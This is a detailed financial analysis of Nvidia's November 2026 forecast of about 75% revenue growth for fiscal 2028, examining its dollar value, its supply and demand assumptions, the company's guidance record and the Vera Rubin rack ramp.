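# Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue forecast, raised in November 2026

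## What Nvidia forecast and what it said the forecast assumes

Nvidia, an American company that designs the processors that run much of the world's artificial intelligence, expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. In August it had forecast about 70%. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, gave the higher figure on 17 November 2026, on the conference call about third-quarter results. She was also interim chief executive that day, because Jensen Huang had resigned the week before (the board has since reinstated him). Kress repeated the forecast on 1 December at a UBS technology conference, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

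Growth of 75% would be a slowdown from the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 25 October, when Nvidia's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that. For the fourth quarter, which includes an extra week, the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. Analysts had expected less, $109.1 billion for the third quarter and $125.1 billion for the fourth, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

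### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia's business centers on the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which makes it well suited to training and running AI models. Nvidia now sells most of its data center GPUs as part of larger systems. Its newest platform, Vera Rubin, succeeds Grace Blackwell and began shipping in August 2026. It combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) and Nvidia's networking equipment. The standard unit is a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one machine.

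Nvidia sorts its data center customers into two groups. The first is the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The second, ACIE, covers AI clouds, industry and enterprise. It includes neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI computing capacity, and national AI projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign". The small remainder of Nvidia's revenue comes from edge computing, meaning chips for machines outside data centers, such as PCs and robots. The growth rates below come from *直击英伟达电话会* (郑, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the November call. The second-quarter figures come from the August call, in *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (FactSet, 2026), except the edge computing figure, which is calculated as the remainder.

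| Customers | Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | Third-quarter growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $49 billion | $60.1 billion | 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and enterprise | $40 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Edge computing | about $7 billion | $8.2 billion | 42% |
| Whole company | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 103% |

In August, Kress expected ACIE to drive most of the third quarter's growth and hyperscaler growth to pick up again in the fourth. Instead, hyperscaler revenue rose by about $11 billion over the previous quarter and ACIE revenue by about $7.5 billion. Nvidia beat its forecast for total revenue but misjudged where the growth would come from within a single quarter, and its fiscal 2028 forecast extends fourteen months ahead.

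Huang said in August that the non-hyperscale side was about half of the business and was growing 100% a year. If it were exactly half and kept doubling every year, the other half would have to grow by about 50% for total revenue to grow 75%. Both rates are lower than the ones in the table, though they would apply to a base that has roughly doubled.

The AI laboratories that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, span these groups. Kress said they would contribute about 15% of data center revenue this fiscal year. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达Q3电话会议* (2026) interprets her emphasis on open models, which anyone can download, as a way to show that Nvidia's prospects do not depend entirely on those two companies. That may be right, but labs also rent Nvidia chips through cloud companies, so the share of demand that comes from them could be well above 15%, depending on how Nvidia counts.

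### How firm a figure it is

Nvidia's formal quarterly guidance, published in its written results, gives a dollar amount with a margin of error for a quarter that has already begun. The fiscal 2028 forecast was an approximate percentage with no margin of error, and it did not appear in the written results. Kress gave it before the end of the base year, fiscal 2027, which runs until 31 January 2027. In August she called the 70% a "preliminary expectation". Fortune (2026) described the August forecast as "a rare move" and noted that Nvidia had attached no revenue figure to it. Analysts had until then expected growth of 44%.

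Nvidia's quarterly guidance can be checked against its results. In August the company forecast third-quarter revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, and the result was more than $5 billion above the top of that range. In that case the guidance was closer to a minimum than a central estimate. No comparable record supports reading the 75% forecast the same way. Huang said on the August call that Nvidia had never before guided a year in advance, although Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, reminded him on the same call of an earlier outlook of $1 trillion over three years. The two kinds of forecast have much the same legal status. At the start of the August call, Nvidia's head of investor relations warned that any forward-looking statement might turn out materially wrong and that the company took on no general duty to update it.

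It is unclear whether Nvidia has put the 75% figure in writing. The headline points of its 17 November press release, and Kress's statement beneath them, cover the quarter just ended. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes the 8-K, the form on which Nvidia reported its results to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The summary includes the fourth-quarter guidance but no figure for fiscal 2028. This is only weak evidence that the 8-K has no such figure, since the summary may have left it out.

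Nvidia may have released the new figure before the call. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026), time-stamped 4:38 p.m. Eastern time, reports that Nvidia had raised its fiscal 2028 guidance. The August call started at 5 p.m. If the November call did too, Nvidia had released the figure before Kress spoke, perhaps in the written commentary that its finance chief posts with each set of results. But Fortune marked the story as developing, and its editors may have added the news later without changing the time stamp. Nvidia also delayed its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report that it would normally have filed the same day, and Kress said on 1 December that it was nearly complete. It is safer to treat the 75% as a spoken forecast.

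### The conditions beneath it

According to 郑, Kress said on the November call that the new outlook took into account, among other things, the readiness of data centers and the strength and durability of customers' demand. The other factors presumably include customers' access to capital and the supply of parts, because Nvidia has discussed both at length.

Readiness depends on customers having buildings with enough power and cooling to run their GPUs. Huang said in August that customers now had to secure what the industry calls "land, power and shell" (the shell is the building without the computers) as much as two or three years ahead. On that schedule, customers had to secure many of the sites for fiscal 2028 before Nvidia published any forecast for the year. Kress gave one sign that construction was keeping pace when she said she expected the neoclouds to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts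 of installed capacity, against about 3 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A late building usually delays a sale rather than cancels it, but revenue from a system that slips from January to March 2028 would fall outside the forecast period.

Kress cited several signs of demand in November. The cloud companies' backlog of signed but undelivered business had risen from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. The price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage, had fallen by about 60% since May, which she said had sped up use. GPU rents had risen, and some customers were renewing multi-year contracts at twice the original price.

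The rents seem the most telling of these, if they are typical. Computer hardware normally loses value as it ages, and a customer who pays double for an old chip probably cannot get enough new ones. But "some" contracts could mean very few, and the evidence comes from the seller. High rents also show only that chips were short in November 2026, while the forecast depends on demand lasting through January 2028.

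Nvidia's own statements are least reassuring about its customers' access to capital. Kress, the finance chief, wrote in her November commentary that many neoclouds and frontier labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit could support. Nvidia has been helping to fill that gap with investments and guarantees. In August Kress expected the labs it would support with its own balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business the following year. She said on the November call, where Nvidia also raised its sales forecast, that the company would be more selective about such support. 凤凰网科技 took the new wording as a sign of greater caution with the neoclouds. Nvidia can be more selective and still meet the higher forecast if outside lenders step in, and Kress said that more sources of capital were appearing.

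Nvidia said in August that its outlook included no revenue from data center processors for China, and it excluded them from its fourth-quarter guidance too. Any such sales would therefore be in addition to the forecast.

### The claim that supply sets the number

In August, Kress gave the 70% forecast in her prepared remarks and called it "a supply-constrained outlook". She said supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. She also said customers' own forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year". Taken literally, that would mean the growth rate would double, but the analysts on the call took it to mean that revenue would double, and Huang answered their questions without correcting them.

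Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why Nvidia was confident enough to forecast a whole year. Huang replied that demand was much greater than 70%, and that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%". Later in the call he said, "we have more supply than 70%, but about 70%". This looser wording suggests that Nvidia had some supply in reserve, but he did not say how much.

Rasgon asked what growth would be without the supply constraint, and Huang said "a lot higher". Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked him to rank the possible bottlenecks, including power, buildings, memory and chip manufacturing. Huang answered that the entire supply chain was under strain. This leaves the meaning of "supply" rather vague. A shortage of powered buildings would limit sales just as a shortage of memory chips would, but Nvidia has much less control over the buildings.

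Kress said in August that Nvidia's confidence in its growth came partly from its supply commitments, which are its obligations to buy or pay for components and manufacturing capacity. Outsiders can measure these commitments, which rose from $279 billion in August to $390 billion in November. The increase is consistent with the idea that more supply allowed a higher forecast, but it does not establish it, because most of the new commitments are for memory over several years, and some of that memory will presumably go into systems that Nvidia sells after fiscal 2028.

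Huang also published the number because he wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have the same information, and he said he had told suppliers exactly what he was telling investors. The forecast therefore also serves as a request to suppliers, because Nvidia needs other companies to build factories and production lines, and they are more likely to do so if they expect its revenue to be very large. This gives Nvidia a motive to forecast high. But it also has a reason for caution, since it has promised to pay for $390 billion of supply and would suffer badly if it relied on an exaggerated forecast.

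Kress has kept much of the August claim. In November she said that demand for CPUs far exceeded supply, and that Nvidia was working with its partners to expand capacity for wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one unit. On 1 December, EconoTimes reports, she said that demand for AI infrastructure still exceeded supply, even with new export controls. Nvidia therefore still maintains that there is a shortage. It had made a stronger claim about the 70% growth rate, saying explicitly that the shortage determined it. Her December remark is consistent with the same being true of the 75%, but also with Nvidia having reduced its forecast to allow for buildings finished late or customers who cannot raise the money.

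The difference matters because a shortage protects a forecast. While customers are waiting for supply, Nvidia loses little revenue if one drops out, because the next takes the order. If demand would double revenue but supply allows growth of only 70%, demand could fall 15% below what customers had planned without Nvidia losing any sales. If supply allows growth of 75%, that margin shrinks to 12.5%. Demand may well have grown since August, which would widen the margin again. But customers in a shortage also have reason to ask for more than they need, to get a larger share of the supply, and to the extent that they have done so, actual demand is lower than it appears.

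## What 75% growth means in dollars

Nvidia gave its forecast as a percentage, so the dollar value depends on fiscal 2027 revenue, and the fourth and largest quarter of that year is not over. Revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter (Nvidia, May 2026), $96.2 billion in the second and $115.8 billion in the third. Adding the $130 billion midpoint of the fourth-quarter guidance gives $423.6 billion for the year. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion. The increase of $318 billion is nearly one and a half times Nvidia's entire fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion (Nvidia, February 2026).

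The 3% margin on the fourth-quarter guidance is $3.9 billion either way, which puts the fiscal 2028 total between $735 billion and $748 billion. The word "about" in the growth forecast adds more uncertainty than that margin. Each percentage point of growth is worth $4.2 billion, and if Kress rounded to the nearest five points, she could have meant anything from 72.5% to 77.5%. Together, the rounding and the margin give a range of $724 billion to $759 billion.

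Growth also depends on whether deliveries fall before or after fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January. If Nvidia shipped $5 billion of systems in January 2027 that it had planned to ship in February, its total sales over the two years would be the same, but growth in fiscal 2028 would drop from 75% to 72%. An unexpectedly strong fourth quarter could therefore make 75% growth harder to reach.

### How much of the raise is a higher base

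The new growth rate applies to a higher fiscal 2027 base, Kress said on 1 December, according to EconoTimes. Like most coverage, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes the change only as a rise in the growth rate, which leaves out about half of it.

Nvidia never published the base it used in August. The table estimates it using Nvidia's own guidance for the third quarter and analysts' consensus forecast for the fourth, taken just before the November results.

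| | August (stand-in) | November |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $81.6 billion | $81.6 billion |
| Second quarter | $96.2 billion | $96.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter | $125.1 billion | $130.0 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | $410.9 billion | $423.6 billion |
| Forecast growth | about 70% | about 75% |
| Fiscal 2028 | $699 billion | $741 billion |

On these figures, Nvidia raised its forecast by about $43 billion, which fits the "tens of billions" in Oreskovic's headline. About $21.6 billion of that comes from a $12.7 billion increase in the base, plus 70% growth on that increase. The other $21.2 billion comes from raising the growth rate from 70% to 75% on the new base.

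The stand-ins look reasonable. In August, Gerut (2026) put the 70% forecast at $690 billion to $700 billion in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, which implies a fourth quarter of $120 billion to $126 billion. The bottom of that range would make the raise about $51 billion, with more of it coming from the base. But Nvidia usually beats its guidance, and its managers may well have expected more than $108 billion for the third quarter when they gave the 70% figure. In that case, they already expected some of the increase in the base that was news to outsiders.

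*Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) accepted the claim that supply set the August forecast. A supply limit applies to an amount of hardware, and a good previous year does not raise it. If supply was the limit in August, then by November Nvidia must have found a way to sell roughly $43 billion more in fiscal 2028, on top of about $13 billion more in fiscal 2027, either by supplying more systems or by charging more for the same ones.

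### The extra week

The fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 has a 14th week, according to Nvidia's outlook, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. That makes fiscal 2027 53 weeks long, while fiscal 2028 has 52. For revenue to grow 75% in the shorter year, average weekly sales would have to rise 78%, from $8.0 billion to $14.3 billion.

The adjustment assumes that the extra week adds a full week's revenue. That seems fair for a company that says it ships whatever its suppliers can deliver, though some customers may take deliveries in January that they would otherwise have taken in February.

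The extra week also makes fourth-quarter growth look stronger than it is. Revenue of $130 billion would be 12% more than in the third quarter, but the same weekly sales over 13 weeks would yield only $120.7 billion, or 4% more. Revenue grew 20% from the second quarter to the third. Either growth is about to slow sharply just before the year in which Nvidia expects 75% growth, or the fourth-quarter guidance is low.

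### The quarterly path to $741 billion

If revenue stayed at its fourth-quarter weekly rate throughout fiscal 2028, the year would total $483 billion, 14% more than fiscal 2027. The rest of the 75% has to come from growth during the year. Revenue would have to grow by 14.7% each quarter from the reported $130 billion, or by 17.9% from the 13-week equivalent, which is the fairer comparison.

| Fiscal 2028 | Starting from $130 billion | Starting from $120.7 billion |
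|---|---|---|
| Growth each quarter | 14.7% | 17.9% |
| First quarter | $149 billion | $142 billion |
| Second quarter | $171 billion | $168 billion |
| Third quarter | $196 billion | $198 billion |
| Fourth quarter | $225 billion | $233 billion |

Nvidia's revenue has grown by between 18% and 22% in each of the last five reported quarters. Nvidia could meet the forecast with slightly slower growth than that. Growth of 20% a quarter from the 13-week equivalent would bring in $778 billion, well above the forecast.

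The comparison is less favorable in dollars, which are arguably the better measure because suppliers add capacity one production line at a time. Nvidia's largest quarterly revenue increase was $19.6 billion, in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. If revenue rose by that much in every quarter of fiscal 2028, starting from $120.7 billion a quarter, the year's total would be $679 billion, up 60%. Reaching $741 billion in equal steps would require increases of almost $26 billion a quarter. Even from a higher starting point of $130 billion, it would require $22 billion a quarter.

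Steady growth is a simplifying assumption. If revenue instead grew by 12% in each of the first two quarters, the same as the headline growth in the current guidance, it would have to grow by 20% in each of the last two. On either path in the table, Nvidia would be selling at least $17 billion a week by the final quarter, so if one week's deliveries slipped past the end of January 2028, growth for the year would fall by about four percentage points.

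### Nvidia's record with quarterly guidance

Nvidia has beaten the top of its guidance range in each of the last four quarters. The figure for the first of those quarters comes from FactSet's transcript of the November 2025 call, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

| Quarter | Guidance (plus or minus 2%) | Result | Result above midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, fiscal 2026 | $65 billion | $68.1 billion | 4.8% |
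| First, fiscal 2027 | $78 billion | $81.6 billion | 4.6% |
| Second, fiscal 2027 | $91 billion | $96.2 billion | 5.7% |
| Third, fiscal 2027 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion | 7.2% |

Nvidia's revenue beat its guidance by an average of 5.6%. A beat of that size in the fourth quarter would bring revenue to about $137 billion. This only partly explains the weak guidance, because growth adjusted for the extra week would still be only 10%. Nvidia has also widened the margin of error on its forecast from 2% to 3%, so it may be less sure than usual. The day before the results, Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm, had suggested that Nvidia might give no guidance at all because of uncertainty over its leadership and US policy, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026).

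Four beats of similar size are good evidence that Nvidia sets its quarterly guidance low on purpose and that its suppliers have been delivering, but they are much weaker evidence about fiscal 2028. Nvidia gives its guidance three to four weeks into the quarter, when most of the parts must already be on order and most of the buildings for the systems must be built or nearly built. Little of that is true of systems due in December 2027. Nvidia may predict the next ten weeks of shipments very well without any special knowledge of whether a customer will be able to borrow money a year from now.

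All four quarters also fall within a long run of growth. The first quarter of fiscal 2027 was Nvidia's 14th in a row of growth over the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat (2026), and revenue has grown in both quarters since. It last fell in the quarter that ended in October 2022. The recent record therefore doesn't show how accurate Nvidia's forecasts are when a downturn is coming, which matters most to anyone worried about the 75% forecast.

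### The $500 billion statement

A better test is a statement Kress made in November 2025, about 14 months before the end of the period it covered. The November 2026 call was also about 14 months before the end of fiscal 2028. Kress said in 2025 that Nvidia had "visibility" of $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026. On the same call, Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether $150 billion of that had already shipped, leaving $350 billion for the next 14 months or so. Kress said that was correct and added, "The number will grow."

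Nvidia doesn't separate Blackwell and Rubin revenue from other data center revenue in its results releases, so this test is rough. Data center revenue was $334 billion from late October 2025 to 25 October 2026. It should be about $122 billion in the current quarter if edge computing revenue stays at its third-quarter level, with about $83 billion of that coming before the end of December. The 14-month total would then be about $417 billion, compared with the $350 billion that Kress confirmed. Over the whole two years, the total would be about $549 billion, compared with $500 billion.

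Some of that revenue came from older products. Sales of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, were down to about $2 billion a quarter by the autumn of 2025. Excluding them would bring the two-year total below $500 billion only if they came to almost $50 billion over that period. Networking equipment matters more because it made up about a fifth of data center revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Without it, the two-year total would probably fall short of $500 billion.

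Kress did not say on the call whether networking counted, but the $150 billion suggests that it did. Nvidia's data center revenue from all products, networking included, was only $131 billion in the nine months to 26 October 2025. Leaving networking out would make the $150 billion even harder to explain. (It is hard enough as it is. Perhaps Nvidia was also counting Blackwell systems that it had shipped before 2025, or shipments that it had not yet booked as revenue.)

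So Nvidia has probably exceeded the statement by roughly 10% to 20%. Forecasts that others based on it were lower still. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a research note on the original announcement, estimated from it that data center revenue would be about $300 billion in fiscal 2027. That revenue is now on track for about $394 billion.

This is the best evidence in Nvidia's favor, because it looked about as far ahead as the new forecast does. But the $500 billion counted only business that Nvidia could already see, with more than a year left to take further orders, and Kress said at the time that it would rise. Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Eyes $1 Trillion in Top Two Chip Orders Through 2027* reports that by March she was saying revenue would probably exceed it. The 75% is a forecast of all Nvidia's revenue growth for the year, so there is no similar reason for it to be too low unless Nvidia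 has deliberately held something back.

In March 2026, Huang replaced the $500 billion figure with "at least" $1 trillion through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia has described these totals rather loosely. Kress spoke of visibility of revenue, while Axios reports that Huang spoke of orders. In its summary of the March conference, Nvidia called the $500 billion "demand" it had seen a year earlier, although Huang had announced the figure only about five months before the conference.

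The $1 trillion in sales that Huang called a minimum in March excludes networking and processors based on technology licensed from the chip company Groq, according to *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion* (Nellis and Cherney, 2026). If data centers keep their present share of revenue, 75% growth implies about $1.28 trillion of data center revenue over fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. Subtracting a fifth for networking leaves just over $1 trillion, so the fiscal 2028 forecast is close to Huang's minimum. Analysts who still expected 44% growth in August had either discounted his figure or assumed that it included networking.

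## Whether enough Vera Rubin systems can be built

To reach $741 billion in revenue in fiscal 2028, Nvidia needs its suppliers to build tens of thousands of Vera Rubin racks in a year. The racks have sold quickly since their launch in August, and suppliers look able to build enough of them. The greater risk is in switching factories and customers from one product to the next.

### From chip to working rack

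Besides its 72 GPUs, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 36 CPUs, network cards, data-processing chips and switches, according to NVIDIA. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* lists 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 54 terabytes of slower memory per rack. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that the rack draws about 225 kilowatts, 50% more than the previous generation's GB300 rack.

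TSMC makes the GPU chips on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins them to their memory. Other factories mount the packaged GPUs and the CPUs on boards and build these into trays. An assembler such as Foxconn or Quanta slides the trays into a rack, connects the power, switches and liquid cooling, and runs it to check for leaks and bad connections. The data center operator then installs the rack, tests it again and accepts it. A shortage at any of these steps can delay the finished rack even when the GPUs are ready (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*).

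Nvidia books revenue when control of the goods passes to its direct customer, generally on shipment or delivery, according to the accounting policy in its annual reports. Its direct customers include assemblers, so it can report revenue from chips that are sitting in an unfinished rack. If racks start failing their tests, Nvidia's sales may not fall until the assemblers have more parts than they can use and order fewer.

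### The first quarter of shipments

Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia had predicted that amount in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, so the rise from first shipments to full volume began as planned.

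Nvidia calls Vera Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history. That is true in dollars, but Nvidia is a much bigger company now, and relative to its size it is changing products more slowly. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first full quarter of shipments, which ended in January 2025, and that was 31% of data center revenue. Vera Rubin's $20 billion was 19%.

Racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by 17 November, and were due to start soon at SpaceXSI, according to the press release TechPowerUp reprinted. Nvidia gave no quantities, so a listed customer might have only one working rack. The release also announced that Oracle and Google had made Vera Rubin systems generally available to their own customers. This is better evidence, because a cloud company is unlikely to rent out machines it has not accepted.

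The largest cloud companies needed only about a month to get Vera Rubin running in production, Kerravala reports, compared with two months for Grace Blackwell. If later customers can do the same, fewer racks will sit waiting to be installed. But Nvidia's engineers probably helped more with the first deliveries than they will with later ones, and the largest cloud companies have more experience with liquid-cooled racks than most neoclouds.

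### How many racks the forecast implies

Data centers made up 93% of Nvidia's third-quarter revenue. The same share of fiscal 2028 revenue would be $689 billion. Some of that will come from products other than racks, such as smaller servers, CPUs sold separately and the networking equipment that links racks together. TrendForce expected 2026 shipments of all NVL72 racks, including Grace Blackwell, to be worth $226 billion (林, 2026, *GB300からVR200へ*). That is 57% of the $394 billion in data center revenue Nvidia is on track to report for fiscal 2027. The share should rise as the racks become more expensive, so the table below uses an assumed share of 60% to 80%.

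Estimates of the price of a Vera Rubin rack vary mainly because of memory. Morgan Stanley estimated that a large cloud company would pay about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, Tom's Hardware reports. The price falls to about $6.7 million if the customer buys the memory modules itself, according to Longport. Bernstein estimated $9.1 million, assuming higher memory prices in 2027, Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

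| Racks' share of data center revenue | At $6.7 million a rack | At $7.8 million | At $9.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% ($413 billion) | 62,000 racks | 53,000 | 45,000 |
| 70% ($482 billion) | 72,000 racks | 62,000 | 53,000 |
| 80% ($551 billion) | 82,000 racks | 71,000 | 61,000 |

These numbers are probably too low, because the calculation counts every rack as a Vera Rubin and Nvidia will still be selling cheaper Grace Blackwell racks in 2027. It also counts the whole price as Nvidia's revenue, although part of it goes to the assembler and to makers of other parts. At Morgan Stanley's estimates of $55,000 per GPU and $5,000 per CPU, Nvidia receives $4.1 million per rack for those chips. Its switches and network cards add to that, but probably not enough to reach $7.8 million.

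Another method starts from the number of racks shipped in 2026, which the Japanese bank Nomura puts at 60,000. The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack cost almost $4 million, 57% more than those in the rack it replaces, according to Wccftech. If GPU revenue from racks has to grow 75%, the same rate as the rest of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia needs about 67,000 racks in fiscal 2028 if all of them are Vera Rubin, or about 74,000 if a quarter are still Grace Blackwell. For simplicity, this method treats all the 2026 racks as Grace Blackwell, which is slightly wrong.

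Taken together, the two methods suggest 60,000 to 80,000 racks, or about 1,150 to 1,550 a week. If Nomura is right about 2026, assemblers are already building about 1,150 a week, most of them Grace Blackwell. They would need to build up to a third more, and change over most of their production to the new product. (At 225 kilowatts each, 70,000 racks would draw almost 16 gigawatts, so finding sites may well be harder than finding factory space.)

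### What analysts expect factories to deliver

EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that Nomura expects 75,000 NVL72 racks in 2027, near the top of the range above. In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) forecast growth of more than 50% in rack shipments, which would mean over 90,000 racks if applied to Nomura's 60,000. Dividing TrendForce's $710 billion by Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million a rack gives 91,000. The $710 billion is more than the $689 billion that Nvidia's forecast implies for its entire data center business. Both figures can be right only because other companies receive part of what customers pay for a rack.

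Both firms were forecasting shipments. If they are right, assembly capacity is at least that large, but their forecasts do not show how much more the factories could build. The assemblers disclose little. For example, ASUS plans to ship more Vera Rubin racks in the fourth quarter of 2026 but gave no volume, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 2026 Vera Rubin Rack Ramp Without a Volume Target* (2026).

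Nomura's forecast for 2027 is also limited evidence about supply. The bank raised it from 66,000 racks because SpaceX plans to expand its computing capacity, which is a reason to expect more demand. But it cut its estimates for 2026 from 62,000 racks to 60,000 and from 2.02 million Rubin chips to 1.63 million, blaming poor yields of the newest high-bandwidth memory, tight packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling denser racks.

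The missing 390,000 chips would have filled about 5,400 racks, yet Nomura removed only 2,000 racks from its forecast, presumably because it expects Grace Blackwell racks to make up much of the difference. The remaining 1.63 million chips would fill about 22,600 racks. Nvidia's $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue by late October represents only 2,600 to 4,800 racks, depending on how much of each rack's price Nvidia receives. Deliveries can hardly rise fast enough in November and December to use up the rest, so many Rubin chips will probably be in boards, trays and unfinished racks at the end of the year. Some of this inventory is normal for a new product, but it means a fault found late in assembly would affect a lot of hardware.

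*Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) also reported that Vera Rubin faced supply constraints in the fourth quarter. Such delays would help explain why Nvidia's guidance for that quarter implies only 4% growth after adjusting for the extra week. They would not necessarily hurt fiscal 2028 revenue, since a rack delivered in February instead of January counts toward fiscal 2028 and makes 75% growth easier to reach.

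### Changing products during fiscal 2028

Nvidia will sell three generations of racks in fiscal 2028. TrendForce expects demand for GB300 racks to stay strong through the first half of 2027, and Vera Rubin to make up the largest share of the year's shipments. Vera Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version, is due in the second half. Its successor, Feynman, follows in 2028, probably too late to affect this forecast much.

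A change of product can delay sales even when demand is strong. New parts usually have lower yields at first, and assemblers need time to learn how to build and test the new rack. Suppliers may also have stopped making parts for the old rack, so Nvidia can't always sell more of it to fill the gap. Customers may postpone orders to wait for the better rack, although this is less likely in a shortage. If Nvidia had to ship 15,000 Grace Blackwell racks, about a quarter's output, in place of Vera Rubin racks, it would lose roughly $22 billion of GPU revenue, or about five percentage points of growth.

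Vera Rubin Ultra is the least settled of the three products. Nvidia designed a new rack for it, Kyber, which holds 144 GPU packages instead of 72. On 6 July 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. The delay arose because manufacturers were struggling to make the midplane, a 78-layer circuit board that connects the computing trays directly to the switch trays and replaces more than 20,000 cables.

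SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design, two existing racks placed back to back, because cloud companies objected to the layout and the extra maintenance. Nvidia had canceled the larger version of the Ultra chip, leaving a smaller one with about half the performance. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to compensate by selling many more racks of the existing type.

*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber reports, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). In late August, TrendForce still described the Ultra's memory and server design as unfinished.

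The two accounts may be compatible, because Nvidia could launch the Ultra chip on time in 2027 in the existing 72-GPU rack and release Kyber in 2028. TrendForce seems to expect something like this, since it counts the Ultra among the NVL72 racks of 2027.

A Kyber delay would have little effect on Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* reports an estimated price of around $21 million for an Ultra rack, nearly three times that of a Vera Rubin rack. If Nvidia had expected Ultra racks to bring in 5% of its rack revenue, or about $24 billion, it could replace that revenue by selling roughly 3,000 more Vera Rubin racks, provided it could get the parts. The delay might even make the forecast easier to meet, because assemblers could spend the whole year building a rack they already know. It would hurt Nvidia later if competitors used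 the time to catch up.

### The Grace Blackwell launch

Nvidia's last platform change, to Blackwell, went badly at first. In May 2024 Huang said Blackwell would start shipping that quarter and customers would have data centers running on it by the end of the fiscal year. In August Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the pattern used to print it, because too few chips were usable. The company moved the production ramp to the quarter that ended in January 2025.

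Press reports in November 2024 and January 2025 said that the racks were overheating and had unreliable connections between chips, and that some of the largest cloud companies had postponed or cut orders. In August 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* attributed slow early shipments to complex assembly and forecast that most of the output would come later in the year.

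Nvidia's total revenue kept rising throughout, because customers went on buying the older Hopper chips and simpler Blackwell servers.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 17% |
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | 12% |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 12% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 6% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 22% |

Growth slowed for three quarters and then recovered. The rack faults explain only part of the slowdown. New US export restrictions also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia estimated that they would cost it about $8 billion in the July quarter alone. Without that loss, growth in the July quarter would have been above 20%. The effect of the transition is clearest in the January quarter, when growth fell by about five percentage points.

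A similar slowdown would still cause Nvidia to miss the forecast. If revenue grew by 12% in each of the first two quarters of fiscal 2028 and by 20% in each of the last two, starting from a 13-week equivalent of $120.7 billion, it would total $686 billion for the year, up 62%.

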